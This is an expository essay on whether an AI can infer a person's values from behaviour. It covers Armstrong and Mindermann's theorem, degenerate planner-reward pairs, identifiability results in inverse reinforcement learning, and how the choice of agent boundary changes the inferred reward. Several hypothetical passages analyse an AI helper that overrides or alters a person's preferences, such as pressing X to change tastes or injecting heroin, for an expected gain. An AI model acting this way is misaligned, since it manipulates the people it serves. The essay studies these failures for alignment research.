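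If the person is a perfect planner, neither pleasure alone nor enjoyment alone explains their choices, since each favours the same choice with or without the injection. A "twisted" reward that counts pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise does explain them. Under this reward, the AI should inject the person, because 1 is more than 1/2. But enjoyment alone also fits if the injection makes people choose heroin whatever they value, and then the AI should not inject, because 1/2 is more than 0. Armstrong adds that one could also describe the person as wanting heroin above all but being unable to pursue it rationally without an injection. This is the equivalent of R(1), with the feast as the annoying obligation.

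Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, formalise the same structure. They add a yes-or-no variable to every state, which never changes during a run and affects only the human's policy. Because the variable belongs to the state, a reward can depend on it. But since it affects only the person's behaviour, it could just as easily describe the inside of their head. If the boundary is at the skin and the heroin is already in the bloodstream, a standard reward for the person can't depend on the heroin, so the twisted reward is no longer available.

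Armstrong and Mindermann also propose a test for whether an AI has overridden someone's reward, which is whether it has put the person in a situation where their behaviour scores far below the best possible. In the ten-turn run, if the outsider presses X after turn four, H loses six points under R(0) and none under R(2). Under R(1) the press helps, but H loses four points because the outsider waited. They accept that their test has "no natural zero or default", so leaving someone alone can count as overriding them. The test helps spell out what each story implies, but an observer can't use it to choose between the stories, because applying it requires choosing a reward first.

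Uncertainty about the reward doesn't necessarily protect the person either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may act on an unlikely reward if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose a helper thinks R(0) is probably right, but considers a second reward possible, in which pressing X changes H's tastes so that each later press of B(1) is worth three points. If the helper leaves X alone, H gets 10 points under either reward. If the helper presses X after turn four, H gets 4 points under R(0) and 22 under the second reward. Pressing X therefore gives H more points in expectation whenever the helper gives the second reward a probability above one third.

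### Whether H has any values

Several readers of the original essay doubted that H had any values to infer. One said that the framework didn't apply, and compared H to a retractable pen. The pen stops leaving marks on paper when somebody presses its button, but nobody thinks it has preferences. Armstrong replied by asking what would make the framework applicable. He wrote that many human values, especially ones people haven't examined much, behave like H and its buttons, in that they are "swayed by random considerations" that may or may not be relevant to value.

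Armstrong cites survey evidence for this. In 1950, only 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions decided the answer for at least 37% of people. Armstrong thinks it's a mistake to ask which answer expressed their real values.

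All three stories about X also apply here. The question about American journalists may have pressured people into an answer they didn't believe, or let them express a belief in press freedom that nationalism had been suppressing. Or it may have reminded them of a relevant fact, that they were asking the Soviet Union for the same favour. The last story seems the most plausible, and on that account question order influences answers less randomly than Armstrong's reply suggests.

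The reader with the pen also answered Armstrong's question. They said a reward is applicable if we need it to decide how to treat the agent, or if the agent actually works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the action that scores best, as a chess computer does. H meets neither condition. We can still model H as if it had a reward, just as we can model any solar system with a planet at the centre by adding enough epicycles, but then the "true" reward is only the one that makes the mathematics easiest.

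Another reader, who thought that even a thermostat was more like a person than H is, imagined chess programs that prefer to keep their bishops. Armstrong asked whether such a program wants to keep its bishops, or wants to win and overvalues bishops because somebody programmed it badly. The program predicts the results of its moves in either case, so meeting the reader's second condition doesn't reveal which reward it has. Armstrong also pointed out that H was an example, not a proof. The proof is the theorem about compatible pairs, which doesn't depend on H resembling a person.

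The objection holds for H, since a one-line rule already predicts every press and adding a reward wouldn't improve the predictions. It is less convincing about people, because nobody can write down their rules. How people learn can also be evidence of what they prefer. The reader with the chess programs described an infant who is offered a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth offer, the infant reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. This change is a reason to think that the infant prefers cupcakes and that the early choices were mistakes. H never learns from its turns, so it offers no such evidence. Even with the infant, some of the change could be an acquired taste, in which case the repetition would itself be a kind of X.

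Someone else, commenting on the repost, proposed using evolutionary fitness to decide what X does. If H is less fit when it presses B(1), then X has damaged it and R(0) is probably right. If its fitness stays the same, R(2) is right. This test has the advantage of using evidence other than the presses, but H has no fitness, and in people fitness is a poor guide to values. A convert who joins a celibate order becomes less fit, but few people would take that as proof that the conversion was a kind of brain damage.

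Another commenter on the repost attributed the problem to the boundary. If "the human" means whatever presses the buttons on a computer, and an AI can fully control which buttons get pressed, the commenter found it unsurprising that the question of what this human wants may have no answer. The commenter was more hopeful about an AI that modelled the human as a physical object and treated the button presses as one source of evidence among others. That approach doesn't help with H, which is only a rule for pressing buttons. The person in the heroin example has a body and a life history to study, but an observer still has to decide whether the drug in the bloodstream is part of the person.

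## The no-free-lunch theorems on planners and rewards

Someone who works slowly may dislike effort, or may want to work fast and be bad at it. The earlier comparisons mostly avoided this ambiguity by assuming a perfect planner while the boundary moved. Here the boundary is fixed and the planner varies. The agent is the worker in the invented workshop, whose output is always ten times the piece rate. The reward fitted to this worker, assuming a perfect planner, was pay minus a twentieth of output squared.

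Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, so further observation would add nothing. A reward can assign any score from -1 to 1 to each action in each state. The observer's only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

### Any reward fits any policy

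Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. In the workshop example, this planner describes a worker who makes ten times the piece rate whether they love money, hate it, or care only about the colour of the door.

The second part is that any planner capable of producing $\pi$ does so, by definition, for at least one reward. So an observer can start with any reward, or with any planner capable of producing $\pi$, and some planner or reward will complete the pair.

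Watching the agent in new environments doesn't identify its reward when its planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its reward can match the agent's behaviour there too. Amin and Singh could remove much of the ambiguity this way, but they assumed a perfect planner. Using probabilities also requires assumptions about the planner, because the probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by how likely each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

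The name "no free lunch" comes from Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorems on optimisation. Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, so a method can do well only by exploiting some feature of the problems it is used on.

### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a helper has to act for the agent without knowing the reward. The helper's *regret* is how far its policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the true reward:

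$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$$

Here $V_R^\pi$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$, and $V_R^*$ is the most that any policy can get. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst possible:

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

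For the reward with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, the helper's regret is the distance from its own policy's value to the top of the gap. Under the negative of that reward, its regret is the distance to the bottom. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so the helper's regret is at least half the gap under one of the two rewards.

For example, suppose the helper chooses how many units the worker makes, from 0 to 40. One reward rises steadily from -1 at 0 units to 1 at 40, and another falls steadily from 1 to -1. The worst choice under either reward loses 2 points compared with the best. Choosing 20 units loses 1 point under both, and any other choice loses more than 1 point under one of them.

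This is a worst case, and the reward that makes the helper look bad may be absurd. But an observer who calls it absurd is already assuming that some rewards are more likely than others.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs from the policy alone and call them degenerate. The first combines the planner from the proof, which they call indifferent, with the zero reward. On this account, the worker makes ten times the rate without wanting anything.

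The second uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward, $R_\pi$, gives 1 point for the action that the policy picks and 0 for everything else. The worker now wants to make exactly ten times the piece rate, for its own sake, and always succeeds. (R(2), the reward that matched every press of the three-button machine, was of this kind.)

The third pair negates both the planner and the reward of the second. The negative of a planner is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so the negative of the greedy planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. Under this pair, the worker loses a point by making exactly ten times the rate, and does so every month because they always choose the worst option available.

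The same double negation turns any compatible pair into another compatible pair, since $-p(-R) = p(R)$. Negating the original reward gives a worker who enjoys effort and hates being paid, and the negated planner chooses the output that worker likes least. The output that minimises $\text{output}^2/20 - \text{rate} \times \text{output}$ is again ten times the rate.

All five pairs predict the worker's output perfectly at every piece rate. They differ in what a helper should do. Suppose the rate is 3, the helper can choose any output up to 40, and it can also add a gift of 20 to the worker's pay:

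| Planner and reward | Output the helper picks | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, pay minus effort | 30 | 20 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Any | 0 |
| Greedy planner, $R_\pi$ | 30 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner, $-R_\pi$ | Any except 30 | 0 |
| Worst-choice planner, effort minus pay | 0 | -20 |

### Why short descriptions don't settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They write it $K_L$ because the length depends on the programming language $L$.

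Given any compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. From the policy, it can build the indifferent planner and pair it with the zero reward, or build $R_\pi$ and pair it with the greedy planner. It can also negate both the planner and the reward. Each of these operations takes little code in an ordinary language; the greedy planner, for instance, is a short loop that keeps the best action found so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a pair into a degenerate pair, or into its negative, adds at most $c$ to the length of the pair's shortest description.

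Proposition 7 follows quickly. Let $(p, R)$ be the simplest pair compatible with the policy. In a c-reasonable language,

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within $c$ of the shortest possible description. By the same reasoning, Proposition 8 says that the complexity of any compatible pair differs by at most $c$ from that of its negative.

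The proofs of both propositions assume a c-reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible languages have a small $c$, and they concede that one could invent a language in which the pair we want is the single character "0" and all others are extremely long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a language that made it hard to write a minus sign would be odd.

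Measuring running time as well as length doesn't make the sensible pair simpler than the pairs with indifferent or greedy planners. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for every action it scores, unless it can read the code of its reward. In that case, it can recognise that the code contains a policy and run that policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of this.

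They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still divide the complexity in any proportion by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

### Is the sensible pair really more complex?

Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs close to the minimum. It does not show where the *sensible* pair lies, meaning the one that matches human judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it lies well above the minimum (Conjecture 9) and support this with informal arguments.

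One reason to expect a sensible pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones is that human biases are complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this effect, called anchoring, in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the first two, the agent never falls short of the best, and under the third it falls short by one point at every step.

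They also argue that whether a pair is sensible depends on who judges it. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to standard decision puzzles and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and haven't found one.

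Critics object that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, when the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest alternative. Human behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest program that generates it might work by representing what people want and how they pursue it. The shortest description of a chess program's moves, for example, almost certainly mentions checkmate. A degenerate account, in which the program wants nothing and moves as a program seeking checkmate would, is longer because it contains the sensible account.

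The difference might be only a few symbols, but that can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a planner-reward pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. Pairs within $c$ of the minimum complexity can therefore have very different prior probabilities, unless $c$ is tiny.

The critics add that the argument would prove too much. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty void governed by a law that lists every event in history, or as a complete list of events governed by a law that does nothing. Nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But physicists mainly want predictions, and adding two minus signs that cancel out doesn't change a theory's predictions. A helper acts on the reward without the planner, so the signs no longer cancel. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*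 draws a related distinction between Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict someone, and a "preference stance", which they take to find out what would satisfy that person.

The workshop example suggests that the critics have a better case against Conjecture 9 than against Proposition 8. "Maximise pay minus effort" and "minimise effort minus pay" are the same length in any language that treats maximising and minimising alike, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the first. "Ten times the rate" is shorter than either reward formula, so for this worker simplicity probably favours a degenerate pair. But a worker with a one-line rule is a poor guide to whether the same is true of people, and Conjecture 9 remains unsettled.

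### Requiring the planner to be good at its job

Another proposal is to require the planner to be effective, so that the agent does much better by its own reward than it would by acting at random. This excludes three rows of the table, because no agent can do better than random at the zero reward and the two negated pairs do as badly as possible.

The greedy pair passes, because its planner gets every available point. To exclude it, supporters of the proposal also ask for a simple reward. They argue that $R_\pi$ contains the entire policy and would be huge for a real person. But the worker's policy is "ten times the rate", so $R_\pi$ is simple and the worker's greedy pair passes both tests.

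Assuming that people are effective can also mislead an observer. If people are unknowingly making the future worse than random action would, the observer has to conclude that they want the worse future. Excluding a few absurd rewards does not bring the observer close to the right one either, because a great many wrong rewards remain. Supporters reply that a single test can exclude whole classes of harmful rewards. That seems right, but nobody has shown that the remaining rewards are safe to act on.

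### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone wants even though the theorem applies to them too.

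One candidate assumption is that expressions of regret are sincere. Suppose someone is equally likely to get a sword or a phone as a present, and says they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the phone. If they are sincere, they prefer the sword. Without that assumption, they may just like saying those words on those occasions. Even with it, they could be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, tries to hide this, and fails. Watching what they do to get a sword would help. But people thank relatives for presents they dislike, so somebody would have to write a long list of exceptions to the assumption.

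An observer might instead look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with wanting the money and judging Bob's hand by the odds, but also with wanting to flatter Bob by losing and judging his hand by his confidence. If she runs on a program, its code could show whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

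Anyone reading the code has to assume that a variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. *Figuring out what Alice wants* extends the idea to people, who label outcomes in their mental models as better or worse. Its author calls the general problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because an AI could learn the assumptions people already make about one another. A commenter objected that those assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences are. The author agreed that the assumptions are no easier to learn, but thought an observer who looks inside the brain could learn both. Looking inside the brain avoids Theorem 1, which concerns only policies, but it requires a new normative assumption about which internal labels count as preferences.

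*Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks where the reward is already known. For instance, an observer could watch the worker play games with cash prizes, and use what they learn about the worker's mistakes to interpret the worker's behaviour in the workshop. The observer then has to assume that the worker wanted the prizes and that behaviour relates to reward in the same way at work.

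### What recent results assume about the planner

Most recent work on identifying rewards fixes the planner in advance, usually as some version of noisy rationality. This excludes planners that ignore their reward, but some ambiguity remains. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)*, even an observer with unlimited data and full knowledge of the environment can't distinguish $r$ from

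$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on the next step, $s'$ is the next state, and $h$ can assign any number to each state. The agent gains $h$ points on entering a state and loses them on leaving, so its choices don't change. A commuter who gains five points by stepping onto a bridge and loses five by stepping off has no new reason to cross it. If the reward depends only on the state, whether the observer can recover it up to a constant depends on the environment's transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* extends the general result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't learn the rewards for actions the agent never takes.

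$R_\pi$ also has a noisy counterpart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a "trivial estimator" that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If an agent picks one option 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, the scores are about -0.31 and -1.31. Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, these scores reproduce the same percentages. They also make every state equally valuable, so the future has no effect on the choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* notes that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward of the assumed kind that fits it. If the agent doesn't plan in the assumed way, the method still returns a definite reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

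Economists often deal with this by choosing an anchor, an action whose reward they treat as known in every state. Suppose a noisy worker chooses among five outputs at each of three piece rates. The reward contains 15 numbers, but the policy contains only 12 free ones, because the five probabilities at each rate add up to one. If we assume that making nothing is worth zero at each rate, 12 unknowns remain, and the policy can determine them. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will still fit the policy perfectly, but it will be false and may give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

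One can also assume the reward and infer the agent's beliefs. The same survey cites a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win each game, and used their serves to estimate how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* examines how much behaviour reveals about an agent's model of the world, including its rewards. It works out which actions an AI might take in changed conditions under any model that fits its observed behaviour, rather than choosing one model.

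Other agents make rewards harder to infer. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* divides each agent's reward into what it wants for itself and how much it cares about others. Even an observer who knows how altruistic everyone is can't generally recover what each agent wants for itself without seeing the agents in several different groups. On the fruit farm, an observer would need to watch the pickers work in more than one circle of friends. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games (2026)* considers a boundedly rational player who responds to another player's strategy. One fixed pair of strategies can be too little to recover the exact reward, or even to find a reward that reproduces the player's responses as closely as one likes.

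### Separating goals from beliefs, and ends from means

Asking people to choose between short recorded episodes gives an observer evidence that a policy alone doesn't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person comparing two episodes of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, one with a short walk to the left and the other with a longer walk. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps round to the treasure on the right will prefer the short walk. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct then infers that the person wants the robot on the left.

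Marklund and Van Roy instead score an episode by the reward earned in it plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Under two axioms, if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce all of someone's choices between episodes, then $r$ provably expresses what the person wants correctly. For example, one can separate $r$ from $V$ by comparing an episode that leaves a state and returns to it one step later with an episode that never leaves. Both end in the same state, so $V$ cancels out and the choice depends only on $r$.

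The first axiom is that some reward expresses the person's preferences over whole futures. The second is that they compare episodes by imagining, in a consistent way, what would follow each one, and choose the episode whose future they prefer. The starting point must also eventually stop mattering in the imagined future. Theorem 1 still holds, because someone who always chose the episode they liked *less* would give the same answers with $-r$ and $-V$. The second axiom excludes that person, so it's a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

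Ignoring $V$ can lead an assistant to help in the wrong way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. They prove that a common method of learning rewards can miss this difference completely. If people's choices take the future into account but the method assumes they don't, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps the method learns $V$ instead of $r$, up to a constant.

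In a hypothetical example, a student loses 1 point for each day spent sitting an exam, and passing leads to a qualification worth 100 points that can be earned only once every 1,000 days. The best plan averages about 0.1 points a day. If a learned reward mistakenly gives 1 point for each day spent in the exam, an assistant that maximises it will have the student sit exams every day and never collect the qualification, so the student actually loses 1 point a day. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a three-state example with this structure, even slightly confusing means with ends produces the worst possible result if the final reward is large and rare enough. They expect similar failures in more realistic settings but haven't proved a general theorem.

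## How the choice of boundary relates to the choice of planner

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish three reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward: the reward's units are arbitrary, the observer may have seen the agent in too few environments, and the observer may not know the agent's planner. The choice of boundary is partly a fourth reason and partly a case of the third. An observer who enlarges the boundary can often treat the absorbed part as a piece of the planner and keep the reward unchanged. But some rewards can't be carried over to the larger agent, and an observer who knows the planner still has to decide where the boundary goes.

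### One system, several policies

Suppose the observer knows how every part of the heated house works: the person's single dial setting, the thermostat's nine units per degree and the leak through the walls. A boundary $b$ divides these facts into a policy $\pi_b$, made up of the rules of the parts inside, and an environment $M_b$, made up of the rules of the parts outside. If the person is the agent, the policy is "set the dial to 20". If the person and thermostat are the agent, it is "supply 0.9 × (20 − outdoor) units of heat", and only the weather and the walls remain outside.

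A full explanation of the behaviour is then a boundary, a planner and a reward such that

$$p(R) = \pi_b$$

An observer can vary the planner $p$ and the reward $R$ while keeping the boundary $b$ fixed. Changing $b$ changes the policy that $p$ and $R$ have to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about compatible pairs requires only a policy with its states and actions, so it applies to each boundary separately. The observer knows every part of the house, so missing data can't explain the remaining disagreement.

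The results about $b$ below are short deductions from these definitions, not published theorems. The closest published claim is more general and less formal. Abel and colleagues argue that calling a system an agent involves four commitments: where its boundary lies, which causal variables show whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. They list the boundary and the goal separately. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

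### If the planner could be anything

If an observer assumes nothing about the planner, then under a given boundary every reward they can write down is compatible with the agent's policy. Moving the boundary can only change which rewards they can write down, because a standard reward depends on the agent's actions and on the state of things outside the agent.

Enlarging the boundary shortens the list. When the worker in the workshop is the agent, a reward can mention the product price, the piece rate and the output. When the whole firm is the agent, the piece rate is internal, and only the price and the output are left. The larger agent gets no new variables in exchange, since whatever it does to its surroundings was already an event in the smaller agent's environment. (Heat is an action of the person and thermostat together, but a reward for the person alone could mention heat too.)

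Half the product price can partly replace the lost variable, the wage. The owner always paid that rate, so a reward for the firm can use half the price wherever the worker's reward used the wage, and the two agree on every month in the record. But when the law sets a minimum rate of 4 at a price of 6, the wage rises to 4 while half the price is still 3, so the firm's reward does not reflect the pay rise.

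An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns very little about the agent's values by settling the boundary. Even if the observer knew for certain that the agent was the worker alone, the worker might hate money and earn it only because of bad planning.

### If the planner is known

Assuming a perfect planner rules out most of the candidate rewards, but the inferred reward still depends on where the boundary is drawn. In the heated house, the person and thermostat together have an ideal of 20 °C and a fuel weight of $k = 1/9$, while the simplest fit for the person alone is an ideal of 18 °C with no fuel weight. In the workshop, the weight on effort is 1/20 for the worker, zero for the owner and 1/10 for the firm. Within each example, the record and the planning rule are the same, and only the boundary changes.

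Assuming that the agent plans perfectly does not rule out any boundary if the observer allows every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's $R_\pi$, which rewards an agent only for following its policy, makes the behaviour optimal under any boundary. An observer can write such a reward for a person, a firm or an odd collection of parts, such as the left half of a stapler.

Restricting the possible rewards helps the observer rule out some explanations. An observer who insisted that the firm's reward include the true burden of effort on the worker would have to conclude either that the firm plans badly or that it isn't the agent. But the observer needs knowledge of the reward to rule out a perfectly planning firm, since knowledge of the planner alone wouldn't be enough.

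The closest published support comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They study an observer who assumes the wrong transition function, and measure the resulting error in the inferred reward as a distance from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated. For perfect and noisily rational planners, they prove that an observer whose transition function is even slightly wrong is not guaranteed to infer a reward within 0.5 of the true one.

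The child at the sweet machine, who pays half a point a press, shows how so small a mistake can matter. Suppose the child really values a sweet of either colour at 1. An observer who believes that the colours are equally likely could also fit the child's steady pressing with a reward of 101 for red and -99 for blue, since these average 1 as well. If red in fact comes up 49% of the time, the average under that reward is

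$$0.49 \times 101 - 0.51 \times 99 = -1$$

and the child ought to stop at once. The observer has accepted a reward that the child's real behaviour contradicts, because of an error of one percentage point.

Moving a boundary usually changes the environment by far more than that. But it also changes the states and actions, which the theorem holds fixed, so the theorem applies directly only to an observer who keeps the boundary at the person and gets the thermostat's law slightly wrong. The theorem also describes the worst case over a very wide range of rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower range might avoid it. The heating rewards seem to be one such range. With no fuel term, a small error in the thermostat's law has a small effect. An observer who uses 0.91 instead of 0.9 will infer an ideal of 18.2 °C instead of 18 °C.

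### Counting the absorbed part as planner

An observer who enlarges the boundary doesn't have to change the reward. Let the inner agent have planner $p$ and reward $R$, so that it follows the policy $p(R)$. Let $f$ stand for the part that the larger boundary takes in. It receives the inner agent's policy and returns the policy of the composite agent. In the house, $f$ turns "set the dial to 20" into "supply 0.9 × (20 − outdoor) units". The composite agent's policy is therefore $f(p(R))$, and the planner defined by

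$$p'(R) = f(p(R))$$

produces it from the same reward.

On the heating record, start with a person who wants 18 °C, doesn't care about fuel, and chooses the season's dial setting perfectly. If the person and thermostat now become one agent with that same reward, the agent plans imperfectly, because a perfect planner would keep the room at 18 in all weathers. The alternative is to keep the planner perfect and change the reward to an ideal of 20 with $k = 1/9$. The heat supplied on each kind of day is:

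| Outdoor (°C) | Perfect planner, ideal 18, no fuel term | Imperfect planner, ideal 18, no fuel term | Perfect planner, ideal 20, $k = 1/9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -10 | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Both accounts give indoor temperatures of 17, 18 and 19 °C, as the last two columns show. In one, the household wants a steady 18 °C and misses it by a degree whenever the weather is cold or mild. In the other, it gets exactly the compromise it wants between warmth and fuel.

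So the same thermostat's nine units per degree can be interpreted in three ways. If the person alone is the agent, the figure describes the environment. If the person and thermostat are one agent that wants 18 °C, it describes a flaw in that agent's planning. If we instead assume that the combined agent plans perfectly, the figure becomes part of its reward, as a dislike of burning fuel.

The absorbed part can also come before the inner agent's decision. For a game-playing program that shrinks the screen image, $f$ takes a policy for small images and returns a policy for large ones. The returned policy shrinks the image and then does what the small-image policy prescribes.

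Conversely, an observer can remove a flaw from the planner by making the agent smaller. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper overlooks the cheaper peanuts. If the observer counts the shopper's attention as part of the environment, the shopper is no longer a poor planner.

That manoeuvre works only for some kinds of bad planning, so it reproduces only part of planner freedom. A perfect planner passes on its best policy and nothing else, so $f$ can't respond to anything else about the reward. But how often a noisily rational agent takes the best action depends on how much better that action is, and the choice of a planner that always picks the worst option depends on which option is worst. Two people who both like tea best may disagree about whether coffee or juice is worse, and a device that receives only "tea" can't serve each of them the drink they like least. With two options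 it can, by always giving the option that wasn't chosen, like a light switch wired backwards.

There is also a limit in the other direction, because the reward carries over to the larger agent only if it doesn't depend on anything inside the absorbed part. The worker's reward depends on pay, which falls inside the firm's boundary. The firm's reward can't depend on that variable, and no choice of planner can restore it. In this respect, the boundary is a fourth source of ambiguity.

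### When moving the boundary makes no difference

An observer can sometimes move the boundary without changing the inferred reward. Suppose that no candidate reward depends on anything inside the part that moves. Suppose also that the inner agent knows how that part works and, by acting through it, can bring about every outcome the composite agent could, with the same information and the same penalties. Both agents then choose among the same outcomes with the same scores, so the same behaviour is best for both. A perfect planner's behaviour therefore fits exactly the same rewards under either boundary.

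The person who could reset the dial every morning without inconvenience, and who knew the thermostat's law, meets this condition. That's why both boundaries gave an ideal of 20 and $k = 1/9$. The other versions of the example fail the condition for different reasons. Someone who sets the dial once a season can't keep the room at a steady 18. Someone who finds the walk to the dial a nuisance can, but the composite agent's reward leaves out that nuisance. Someone who thinks that a dial at 20 always delivers 20 °C has every option available but is wrong about the temperatures they produce.

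The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent may lack options that would have made no difference to the inference. Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes about a person's options can cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and a robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first, then the robot's loss from one mistake equals its gain from the other, and its average loss is zero.

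An observer who habitually counts the equipment as part of the person will tend to credit the agent with too many options, and will make no opposite mistakes to offset the error. One of Freedman and colleagues' simulations shows how crediting someone with too many options can lead to a worse plan. A person crossing a grid considers only routes that finish at a goal square, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot assumes that the person also considered and rejected a route that avoids all the lava but finishes elsewhere. Its resulting plan scores 0.666 points worse than it would have with the right set of options, when reaching the goal is worth 2. If the robot had treated the person's habit as part of the environment, it would not have counted that route among the person's options.

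In the randomised simulations, robots that assumed too many options also tended to be less sure of the reward than they should have been. In the heated house, the wider boundary instead made the observer more sure, narrowing a line of possible rewards to a single one. This seems to be because the wider boundary added decisions as well as options. It turned one decision about a dial into three decisions about heat, and an observer who treats all three as the person's own decisions counts more evidence than the person supplied.

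Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for which mistakes about a noisily rational planner are tolerable. The true planner has to behave like the assumed one working from a slightly altered reward:

$$p_{\text{true}}(R) = p_{\text{assumed}}(t(R))$$

where $t$ changes the reward's ranking of policies by no more than the error the observer will accept. A wrong value of $\beta$ always passes, because the altered reward is just the original multiplied by a positive number.

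The condition suggests a way to judge how much harm an absorbed part does. The part acts after the planner, as $f(p(R))$, and the observer can ask what change to the reward would have had the same effect. For the thermostat there is an exact answer. A person who wants $x$ degrees and ignores fuel, working through the thermostat, produces the same heat as a perfectly planning composite agent with an ideal of $x/0.9$ and $k = 1/9$. For $x = 18$, that is two extra degrees and a concern for fuel that the person never had. (This is an illustration, not an application of the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover perfect planners on this scale of distance, because two rewards can agree about the best policy and still rank the others differently.)

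### Optimal values and the learning program

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different boundary problem that is easy to confuse with this one. In Jiang's smallest example, there is only one action, and situations A and B are equally likely. The action's optimal value is 1 in A and 0 in B if the agent can tell them apart, but 0.5 in both if it can't.

The learning program in the example predicts rewards by minimising squared error and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It has only one prediction to choose from, which is 0.5 everywhere. A standard analysis guarantees that such a program will earn at least

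$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

on average. Here $v^*$ is the best possible average, 0.5. $C$ reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one. The error from limited data, $\epsilon$, is zero. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the average squared gap between the true values and the closest prediction the program can make.

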